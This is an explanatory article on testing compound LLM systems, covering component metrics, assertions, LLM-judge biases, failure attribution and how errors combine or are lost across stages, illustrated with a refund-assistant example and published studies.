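# Evaluating compound LLM systems: component metrics, assertions, feedback and failure attribution

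## What compound systems are and how they are tested

A compound AI system is software that produces one result through several interacting parts. Some parts are calls to a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to written instructions called a prompt. Others are retrievers that fetch documents, tools such as a payment service, or ordinary code. People who test such a system want to know whether the whole system works and, when it doesn't, which part to change, but few tests answer both questions.

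The term "compound AI system" dates from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a February 2024 post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined it as a system that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", such as repeated model calls, retrievers or external tools. They observed that the best results increasingly came from engineering around a model. For example, AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtered them. Among businesses' LLM applications, 60% used retrieval and 30% chained several steps, according to figures from the data company Databricks. Zaharia and colleagues also noted that a spam classifier's success rate is easy to track, but an LLM agent that does the same job with a varying number of steps and outside calls is much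 harder to monitor and debug.

A survey by Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, puts the definition into mathematical form. The system is a directed graph, and each node is a component with its own input and output. Node i computes

Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

where Θᵢ covers whatever a developer can adjust, from model weights to the wording of a prompt. The input Xᵢ consists of the outputs of the nodes that feed into i, strung together. Which connections are live can change from run to run, depending on the query and on what earlier nodes produced. The point at which one component's output becomes another's input is an interface. A lot of trouble starts at interfaces, because fᵢ can be a perfectly good function and still receive a bad Xᵢ.

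### Workflows and agents

Compound systems differ in how they decide which component runs next. Anthropic's December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where a model chooses the next step as it goes. An agent can also be one component inside a workflow. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters. Agents suit tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted, but they cost more and give errors more room to compound.

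Government testers have only recently begun to treat systems of either kind as a separate subject from models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. After its members met in San Diego in December 2025, the UK's institute, UK AISI, reported a consensus that evaluators should test systems, but no settled way to do it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which the network posted on 8 July, argues that risks change form as a model becomes a product. A bare model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous system may pay out the wrong refund, even if the model has a high leaderboard score.

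Singapore AISI also bases the choice of test on the architecture. Checking for the exact sequence of tool calls makes sense in a workflow, where any departure from the sequence is a fault. It can mislead when testing an agent, which may reach the right result by a route its designers never considered. There is still little official guidance beyond this. The network's more formal guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests of models and excludes evaluations of agents.

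### A refund that goes wrong

The wrong refund makes a good worked example, partly because it is such a common error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent rule violation across the models. (A language model did the judging, so the exact counts deserve some caution.)

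Take an invented refund assistant for an online shop. It is a workflow with four model calls. A query rewriter condenses the customer's message into a short request. A planner reads the request alongside the order record and the refund policy, and decides what to do. A tool router turns the plan into a precise call to the payment tool. The tool runs, and a reply writer tells the customer what happened. One run goes like this:

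| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | "One of the two desk lamps in order 4417 arrived cracked. The other is fine. Can I have my money back?" | Refund request: desk lamp damaged on arrival, order 4417 |
| Planner | The rewritten request, the refund policy, and the order record (desk lamp, quantity 2, line total $80) | Damage on arrival qualifies. Refund the desk lamp line. |
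| Tool router | The plan and the order record | Issue refund: order 4417, amount $80.00 |
| Payment tool | The router's call | Success: $80.00 returned to card |
| Reply writer | The rewritten request and the tool's result | "We're sorry your lamp arrived damaged. We have refunded $80.00 to your card." |

The shop owed the customer $40, but a reviewer could look at any single row and find little to object to. The rewrite is short and true, the plan follows the policy, the router copied the line total correctly, and the reply describes the payment accurately. No component raised an error, so this is a silent failure, a run that misses its goal while every status code reads "success". The table is a simple trace, the ordered record of one run's model calls, tool calls and their results.

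### Five test signals

A component metric scores one component on its own inputs and outputs. For the query rewriter, it might be the share of test messages whose rewrite keeps both the order number and the complaint, as the lamp rewrite does. These scores are easy to compute once labelled examples exist, but someone has to write the examples for each component and revise them when a neighbouring component changes. Good scores on every component also do not guarantee that the whole system works well.

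An outcome check tests the final result of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the outcome from the trace. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the lamp, an outcome check would read the payment record, find $80 where the test case specifies $40, and fail the run. It would not show which component to fix. Most of the work comes before the first run, since somebody must determine the right answer for every test case and build a sandbox of fake orders and payments that resets between runs.

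An assertion is a true-or-false check on an output or a trace, written as code or as a question to a model. Anthropic sketches a set for a refund agent that includes checks that the refund is at most $100, that its status is "processed", and that the agent showed empathy, the last of which is a question to a model. The lamp refund passes all of these. A more precise assertion would cap the amount at the unit price times the number of damaged items, and the assistant could run it before any money moved, without an answer key. But counting the damaged items in a free-text message takes another model call, which can also go wrong. Assertions written as code take almost no compute to run, but someone has to anticipate the mistake, and a careless assertion will block good refunds.

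Human feedback includes thumbs-down clicks, complaints, corrections by staff and ratings from paid experts. It can reveal problems that no developer thought of. But Anthropic describes user reports as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain the cause. In the lamp case, a customer who received an extra $40 has little reason to report it. When a user does report a mistake, the shop has already paid for it. An expert who read the whole trace would probably spot the error, but expert time is expensive and slow to arrange.

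Failure attribution means naming the component or step responsible for a failed run. It depends on the other signals, since someone must first know that the run failed. In the lamp example, three steps could be responsible. The rewriter dropped the detail that only one lamp was broken, the planner missed the mismatch between a quantity of 2 and a request about one lamp, and the router used the line total instead of the unit price. Changing any of these steps might have reduced the refund to $40, and studies differ on which one counts as decisive in such a case. Attribution takes hours of human reading, or model calls to read or rerun the trace. Real traces are also far longer than the five rows here. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, and they report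 that even the best models find the faulty step with modest accuracy.

### Why ordinary unit tests do not carry over

A unit test runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed expected value. Unchanged code gives the same result each time.

Model calls break that assumption even when developers try to keep conditions fixed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, wherever the provider allowed it, set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Outcomes still varied, and the likely sources include rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on shared servers. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, one that passes half the time scores 0, and one that passes four times out of five scores only 0.36.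 Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all 15 models. This matters more to a shop than the average success rate might suggest, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will get three attempts in a row right only about 42% of the time, by Anthropic's arithmetic.

A single passing test run therefore proves little. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging repeated runs together, with a rule that depends on the property being tested. A required data format should hold in every run, while politeness might only need to hold in a majority. The refund amount, like the format, should be correct in every run.

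The expected value is also hard to specify. The reply writer could apologise for a cracked lamp in many acceptable ways, and a test that compares its text with one stored reply would reject nearly all of them. Huo and colleagues call correctness here "distributional rather than point-valued". Numeric answers can cause similar problems. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce research results, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the grading and other faults and made the surrounding software less restrictive, the score was 95%.

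Fixed inputs are also a problem, because each component in a compound system gets its input from the components before it. Suppose a developer tests the planner on fifty handwritten requests. In service, the planner receives only the rewriter's output. If a colleague then edits the rewriter's prompt, the fifty examples become outdated even though the planner hasn't changed. Dobslaw and colleagues make the same point about conversations and other stateful systems, where substituting static inputs may not be enough.

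Some conventional software testing techniques still work for compound systems. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines traces and assertions with mocking, which replaces a model's reply with a fixed one so that the surrounding code behaves the same way every time. In the refund assistant, a mocked router reply would let a developer check that the amount reaches the payment tool unaltered. Such a test covers the surrounding code but not the model's judgement. The evidence that this approach saves time or money is so far qualitative and comes from case studies.

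Practice seems to lag behind even this. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. Their checks concentrated on basic functions and on restraining high-risk actions, and tests for failures across several tool calls were rare. Public repositories don't show what companies test in private. But Huo and colleagues describe a similar gap in tooling, where developers inspect traces in monitoring products while debugging but seldom turn what they find into automated assertions.

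### The LLM judge

Some qualities of an output, such as whether a reply explains a refund clearly, are hard to check with code. They are usually graded by an LLM judge, a language model that assesses an output or a trace against written criteria. An LLM judge costs far less than a human expert and can handle free text, but it has biases. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a preference for the first of two options, longer answers, text from the judge's own model family and confident assertions, as well as strictness that varies when the criteria are vague.

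*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several of these biases in five judge models. The largest concerned formatting. Shown the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly favoured the Markdown. On a subsample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones.

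Position bias, a frequent subject of earlier warnings, had almost disappeared. The test may understate it, however, because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, where "tie" is an easy verdict. The best configuration matched human preferences 71% of the time, at about a tenth of a cent per judgement. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and they chose between two answers, whereas a judge inside a compound system more often gives a yes or no on a single answer. The kinds of error found here are probably a better guide to such systems than the sizes of those errors.

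NAAIMES advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Anthropic also recommends using a separate judge for each quality and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. The information given to the judge matters at least as much. A judge given only the reply writer's input and output will pass the lamp refund, because the reply reports the payment accurately. It also needs the customer's first message and the order record to catch the error.

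## Why component scores do not determine system performance

Suppose a workflow has four stages, like the refund assistant's four model calls, and a run succeeds exactly when all four are right. Separate tests show that each stage is right 90% of the time. If errors at different stages are independent, meaning that an error at one stage makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the whole workflow succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6%, of the time. But we can't tell from the four scores whether the errors are independent. The success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the errors overlap.

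### Deriving the bounds

If each of a system's four stages makes a mistake in 10 of 100 runs, and any mistake ruins the run, then between 60 and 90 runs succeed, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. If no two mistakes fall in the same run, 60 runs succeed. This is the minimum, because 40 mistakes can ruin at most 40 runs. If all four stages fail on the same 10 runs, 90 succeed. This is the maximum, because any one stage ruins 10 runs by itself.

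For n stages with scores p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all stages right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The left side holds because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate failure chances, here 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The right side holds because the weakest stage is right in every run where all the stages are right. The range widens as the chain grows. With ten stages that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right is 35% if they fail independently, but it can be anywhere from 0% to 90% if they don't.

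For two stages, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relation:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For two stages at 90%, this comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Their example of the extremes is a pair of steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step is right half the time, so multiplying gives 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the pair succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, the pair never succeeds.

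### How errors overlap in practice

The available measurements suggest that errors tend to overlap, partly because some inputs are hard for every stage. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a two-stage pipeline that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each stage produced a set of plausible labels, and Li counted an error when the set left out the true one. Across six open models and two datasets, the two stages' errors had an average correlation of 0.30, although the correlation was close to zero on one task. Li compared stages run on the same model, on different models and with shuffled cases, and concluded that shared difficulty explained the overlap. A correlation of 0.30 would raise the combined success rate of two 90% stages from 81% to 83.7%.

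In a chain, one component's failure is enough to ruin a run, so more runs succeed when failures overlap in the same few runs. Li points out that this overlap hurts a system with backups, which fails only when every copy fails at once.

Lin and colleagues found overlap in the same direction in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested there, multiplying the step scores underestimated how many runs were still error-free, at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of question-answering items, they found overlap in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak.

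Errors can also cluster because one mistake leads to the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one in reasoning traces where a model must keep track of a changing state. Clustering makes further errors more likely in a run that has already gone wrong, but for a given average error rate, it also leaves more runs with no errors. The effect is small at these rates. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was correct, a 20-step trace would be free of errors about 53% of the time, compared with 51% if errors with the same average rate were independent.

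So multiplying the component scores may well underestimate system performance, but that is not a safe assumption for a new system, because these studies cover only security classification, household simulations and reasoning puzzles. Component tests also often use cleaner inputs than the components will receive in service, which raises the estimate.

Multiplying the scores gives the exact share of runs in which every stage is right if each score measures how often a stage is right *in runs where every earlier stage was right*. Lin and colleagues derive this from the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the errors depend on one another. However, a developer has to collect these scores from labelled runs of the whole system, and the sample shrinks with each stage. If each stage is right in 90% of the runs that reach it without an error, only 729 of 1,000 runs reach the fourth stage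 without an error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same decomposition to long agent runs. If steps are independent and each is 99% reliable, the chance of a run with no errors drops below half at 69 steps. The paper uses this familiar calculation only as a baseline, because an agent can make a mistake, recover and still succeed.

### When a later stage repairs an error

The bounds above assume that an error at any stage makes the whole run fail. If a later stage can repair an earlier error, the system can succeed more often than its weakest stage. Suppose the first of four stages is right half the time and the other three are each right 90% of the time. Without repair, at most 50% of runs can succeed. If the later stages fix every mistake the first one makes, up to 90% can.

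A later stage can also spoil an answer that was right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, keeps the two effects apart. Let p₀ be the success rate before an extra model call, c the share of wrong answers that the call corrects, and γ the share of right answers that it corrupts. Then

change in success rate = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is exact bookkeeping for any set of tasks where someone has checked the answers both before and after the call. Reitich applied it to 500 arithmetic problems, which one model solved alone and then solved again with another model's worked solution in front of it. The results depended heavily on which model had which role:

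| Model solving the problem | Worked solution from | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |

The formula also shows why the same reviewing stage can help one system and harm another. A reviewer that corrects 30% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones would raise a workflow's success rate from 65.6% to 72.6%. The same reviewer would lower a 95% success rate to about 92%, because so few answers would be wrong to begin with that it would corrupt more answers than it corrected.

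c and γ are also not fixed properties of a model. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured repair and harm on multiple-choice questions in a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at repair as executor, with a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25%. As critic, its repair rate was 3.04% and its harm rate was 1.90%. All the models in these two studies are now old, so the rates matter less than how much they changed with the role and the input.

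Whether a stage can repair an error depends heavily on the input it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a bogus calculation and a wrong answer in the first stage's output in a four-stage maths pipeline. With the open model Qwen3-14B, the pipeline solved about 21% of 120 problems when each later stage received only the previous stage's output, and 60% when the later stages also received the original problem.

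They also tested adding an inspector, an extra model call that reviews the work. In a comparison they label exploratory, accuracy on four open models was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector was given the original problem than when it was not. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no results.

Giving the later stages the original problem text helped even when no fault had been planted. The fault-free Qwen3-14B pipeline solved 87% of the problems when the later stages had the text and 57% when they didn't, so information was being lost between stages that were working normally.

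### Loss at interfaces

A component can do exactly what its instructions ask and still pass on too little, as when the refund assistant's rewriter left out the undamaged lamp. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) describes the limit with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to the sender, and M the message that the sender writes from C. Then

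I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message made from C can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. The theorem assumes an ideal reader, though. A real model may do better with a short, clear message than with a long and confusing context, so only experiments can show how much an interface costs.

The researchers behind the planted-fault experiment measured that cost directly. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, built pipelines of three or four model calls and ran each in two versions, or arms. In the strict arm, the first stage receives the problem and each later stage receives only the previous stage's output. In the full arm, every later stage also receives the original problem. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length are the same in both arms. The difference in accuracy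 is the "decomposition tax":

TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

The study tested 21 open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. Each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark (a "cell") used 200 problems, which were the same for both arms.

The largest tax in the main set of tests was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The four-stage pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict arm and 55.5% in the full arm, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%. On MATH-500, 17 of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline had a tax distinguishable from zero, and on GSM-Hard 16 did. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, supplying the problem again typically recovered about 63% of the gap.

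Bu and colleagues used a placebo to test whether the full arm's longer prompts might help simply by giving the model more text to process. They replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks, and kept the layout and word count. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the real problem did, but accuracy on the three models they tried fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the accuracy lost in the strict arm. They ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, so it did not cover the 40.5-point case. They also did not test how well the strict arm would do if it spent the same number of extra tokens on more reasoning.

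#### One instruction changes the cost

Much of the loss came from how a single stage was told to write its message. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, Bu and colleagues changed only one stage's instruction. It asked either for the numerical quantities and the question, or for those plus "every relationship stated between them". It also asked for either a list or ordinary prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in percentage points was:

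| What the message must include | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A component can score perfectly and still leave out information the next stage needs. If a problem says that Sam has 12 marbles and Ravi has 5 fewer, a component that lists the key information might output "12; 5; how many does Ravi have?" Every item is accurate, and the list would get full marks on a metric that checked for all the numbers and the question. But the list omits "fewer", so the next stage cannot determine whether to add or subtract.

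Among the list versions, asking for the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The choice between prose and a list had a less consistent effect. On MATH-500 it mattered about as much as the content, but on GSM-Hard it mattered very little for most models.

#### Where to show the problem again

If only one later stage of a pipeline can be shown the original problem, a stage further down can be a better choice than the earliest one, even though everything after the earliest stage depends on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first interface restated the problem in full and whose second condensed it. Showing the original problem to the stage that received the condensed message worked better than showing it to the stage that wrote the message, on all seven models and both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B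 on MATH-500, showing it to the receiving stage gained 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 for showing it to every stage. Showing it to the writing stage lost 2.5 points. Showing it to the writing stage was also worse than showing it to neither on all seven models on MATH-500, and on three of seven on GSM-Hard.

This makes sense if the fault lies in the message. The stage that writes the condensed list already has a full restatement of the problem, and giving it another copy doesn't change its instruction to leave things out.

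The team also hoped to predict which stages would suffer a loss without measuring them. Their rule predicted a loss after a condensed message if the receiving stage could only write down the expression to compute, and no loss if it could reason through the problem again. Before running two new pipelines, they sealed seven predictions and the conditions under which they would abandon the rule. Four of the predictions differed from those of a simpler rule based only on the type of interface. Three of those four predictions failed, and the fourth was void.

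In one of the failures, showing gemma-3-12B the problem at a stage where it was free to reason raised accuracy by 46 points, although the rule predicted no gain. Doing the same at a stage where it could only write an expression raised accuracy by 9 points. Bu and colleagues consider the rule refuted and recommend measuring one stage at a time, by restoring the problem to that stage alone and comparing the final accuracy with the strict arm. Their result about placing the repair after the loss still stands because it came from other pipelines.

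#### How far the result reaches

These results come from open models with at most 24 billion parameters working on mathematics, and the size of the tax may differ in other settings. On a non-mathematical task, the tax was smaller in all four available comparisons, which covered only two models. Newer models in the same size range still showed the tax, including gemma-4-12B, which lost 37.0 points on MATH-500. The study did not include the much larger models that many companies use.

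The strict arm is also more restrictive than many real designs, because it withholds both the original problem and every earlier output except the most recent. Even with the problem restored, the full version of the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 cells.

There is some evidence of a similar loss outside mathematics. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studies chains of agents that need several turns to work out a hidden rule, with each agent leaving a short note for its successor. An early agent may see a useful clue without knowing that it matters, and so leave it out of the note. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When agents wrote from the full record, with the same limit of 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest.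 This finding is relevant to any assistant that keeps a rolling summary of a long conversation.

### The 11-day retrieval failure

An interface that works at launch can also break later. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a slide presentation at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, opens with the story of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system's retriever compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A rebuild of the document index changed how the system scaled these numbers, and 40% of the documents it retrieved became irrelevant. The generator kept writing fluent answers from them, but the system's F1, a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Every component's check passed throughout, and nobody noticed the problem for 11 days.

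The 11-day story is best read as an illustration, not a documented incident, because the accompanying paper gives no organisation, date or source for it. The paper analyses 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company systems, but doesn't connect the story to any of them.

The paper does identify a similar case as a company incident. A scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model, but the system kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the problem lasted nine days, until a user complained. The company is anonymous, so outsiders can't check this account either.

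Some caution about the details is sensible. In another incident in the paper, 0.85 becomes 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript and then fails an equality check, but both languages normally store those two values as the same number.

Paul and Nandy list the checks that passed in the 11-day story as latency, error rate and uptime. These health checks show that a component is running but don't score its output. A component metric for retrieval, such as the share of fetched documents that are relevant, would probably have fallen on the first day. The story is therefore a good argument against relying on health checks but a weaker one against component metrics.

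Paul and Nandy's proposed remedy is partly a component metric itself. They place checks between components, including one that requires the retrieved documents to reach a minimum average similarity to the question. Together with a check of the answer against the documents, this caught 73% of silent degradation in their experiments. They planted the faults themselves, in one test system with six components, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. In their collection of incidents, silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

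Response time is a clearer example of how a system can fail even when its components score well. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of running such systems at a large company. A model could meet its own response-time limit and still cause an agent to miss its limit once the delays of several models were combined. To find the bottleneck, the operators had to measure the full response time and break it down by component.

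### What component metrics do well

Component metrics are good at catching regressions, which are changes that make a part worse. If a new prompt lowers one of the four 90% stages in the earlier example to 80%, and errors are independent, the workflow's success rate falls from 65.6% to 58.3%. This drop is smaller than the stage's own, and the workflow's success rate is a noisier measure. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 200 examples per version when testing the stage alone and about 700 full runs per version when testing the workflow. Each full run also takes four model calls instead of one.

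Component scores help more when runs are long. *Position* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for coding agents, notes that an agent can spend hours on one benchmark task and yield very little information. Without component scores, developers must guess whether to change the context, the tools, the checks or how the agent divides the work.

Component metrics help narrow the search for the cause of a failure. If a retrieval system's answers get worse but the generator still scores well on a fixed set of questions with good documents attached, the retriever is the natural place to look next. Scoring the relevance of the documents it returns for recent questions can confirm the suspicion in an afternoon. The test inputs should include some recorded from recent runs, since handwritten ones go out of date.

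If the outcome gets worse while every component score holds steady, the interfaces between components are worth checking. A developer can restore the original input to one stage at a time, as Bu and colleagues did, and see whether the final result improves. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* reports that teams could also isolate the effect of replacing a single component by running the old and new versions side by side. The comparison should include the final result as well as the component's own score, since a component that scores better can still make the system worse.

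## How improving one component can make the system worse

Suppose a shop answers customers' questions with two components, a retriever that fetches passages from its help pages and an answer writer that replies from them. The shop upgrades the retriever. Its recall, the share of questions for which it fetches the right passage, rises from 70% to 80%, but it also fetches more passages that look relevant but aren't. These extra passages lower the answer writer's accuracy from 90% to 78% when the right passage is present, and from 20% to 15% when it is absent.

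If r is the recall, a the writer's accuracy with the right passage and b its accuracy without it, then

system accuracy = ra + (1 − r)b

With these invented numbers, accuracy was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, before the upgrade and 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 65.4%, afterwards. The higher recall alone would have added 7 points, but the writer's weaker answers lowered accuracy by 10.6. To keep accuracy at 69%, the writer would have had to answer correctly 82.5% of the time when it had the right passage.

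Whoever maintains the retriever sees only the better recall. The problem here is that the retriever passes on too much information, unlike in the interface losses described earlier.

### Entangled components

This problem predates LLMs. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) called it non-monotonic error. A better output from one component can leave the system's output no better, or make it worse. They connected this with entanglement, where components influence one another so much that nobody can judge one without accounting for the flaws in its input.

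Their example was a system that captioned photos. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the photo. An older, statistical type of language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the photo. A reranker then compared the candidates with the photo and chose one. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a teddy bear with glasses a low probability and wrote about a person instead.

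Nushi and colleagues wanted to find out which component was most worth improving before building any improvements. They paid crowd workers to correct the components' outputs for 1,000 photos, ran the rest of the system on the corrected outputs, and had workers rate the resulting captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
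| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

When humans corrected the activities (the verbs in the detector's list), the system produced seven fewer satisfactory captions per 1,000. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the lack of any gain is more surprising. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which often couldn't build a sensible sentence around the right verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

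The system's designers expected the detector to be the best place to start, but correcting the reranker helped more. Even a perfect reranker couldn't always pick a good caption, because for 19.2% of the photos most workers found none among the ten candidates. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, which is little compared with the cost of improving the wrong component.

### When retraining is not enough

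In the captioning experiment, the components after the corrected one were not retrained. Retraining them on the better input might have prevented the problem, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that this doesn't always work. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that lowers a model's own test error but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after the downstream models are retrained.

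They explain how this can happen by splitting up the downstream model's error. Let L₀ be the lowest average error that any model could reach from the original data, and L₁ the lowest that any downstream model could reach from the upstream model's output. Let L₂ be the lowest that the chosen type of downstream model could reach from that output, and L₃ the error of the model that training actually produces. Then

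L₃ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂)

An update to the upstream model can increase any of the three brackets:

- **Upstream error (L₁ − L₀)** grows when the upstream model improves at something the downstream model doesn't need. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may end up representing all dogs alike, which makes its output useless for identifying breeds.
- **Approximation error (L₂ − L₁)** grows when the better output has a form that the downstream model can't exploit. For example, a model that can only separate classes with a straight line will struggle if the boundary is now curved.
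- **Estimation error (L₃ − L₂)** grows when the downstream model would need more training examples than it has to learn from the new output.

Systems with two upstream models also have a compatibility error. An update may make one model more accurate but also make its predictions identical to the other's, so the downstream model loses the extra information it got from having both.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right camera images, and the system converts this into depth. Separate detectors then locate cars and pedestrians. They trained a new disparity model with a different objective, which cut the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors on the new model's output.

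Both car detectors got slightly worse with the new disparity model. Their average precision, a detection score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and from 33.6 to 32.8. This is an example of upstream error, because the new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars are.

The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. However, the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the detectors again on nearby pedestrians only:

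| Pedestrian detector | Trained on | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | All pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Point-RCNN | Within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Frustum PointNet | All pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Frustum PointNet | Within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 |

With the narrower training set, the new disparity model helped both detectors. But Point-RCNN's score only returned to about where it started, 34.2 compared with 34.4. The upgrade was worthwhile for Frustum PointNet, which gained three points overall.

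In an LLM system, developers usually revise the prompts of later components instead of retraining them. The shop could tell its answer writer to ignore irrelevant passages, and might then benefit from the better retriever. *Fixes That Fail* gives reason to try this before abandoning an upgrade, but also to measure whether it worked.

### Picking the best model for each stage

If components were independent, a developer could expect to get the best possible system by testing several LLMs at each stage and choosing the best one for each. Sharma, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation*. Their system turns a written request into the layout of a chip that processes light. LLMs identify the parts requested, select matching components from a library, set their parameters and connect them. Ordinary code then produces the layout.

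Sharma and colleagues first ran the whole workflow with each of seven LLMs, on 102 requests with five attempts each. They then built a mixed workflow, using the best-scoring model for each stage. Only part identification improved. Component selection was worse than in any of the single-model workflows, and end-to-end success did not rise. They give no figures for the mixed workflow.

They attribute the result to poor handovers between models, which use different names for things and leave different details unstated. In several runs, the component-selection model produced invalid data fields when fitting the previous model's output into the required template.

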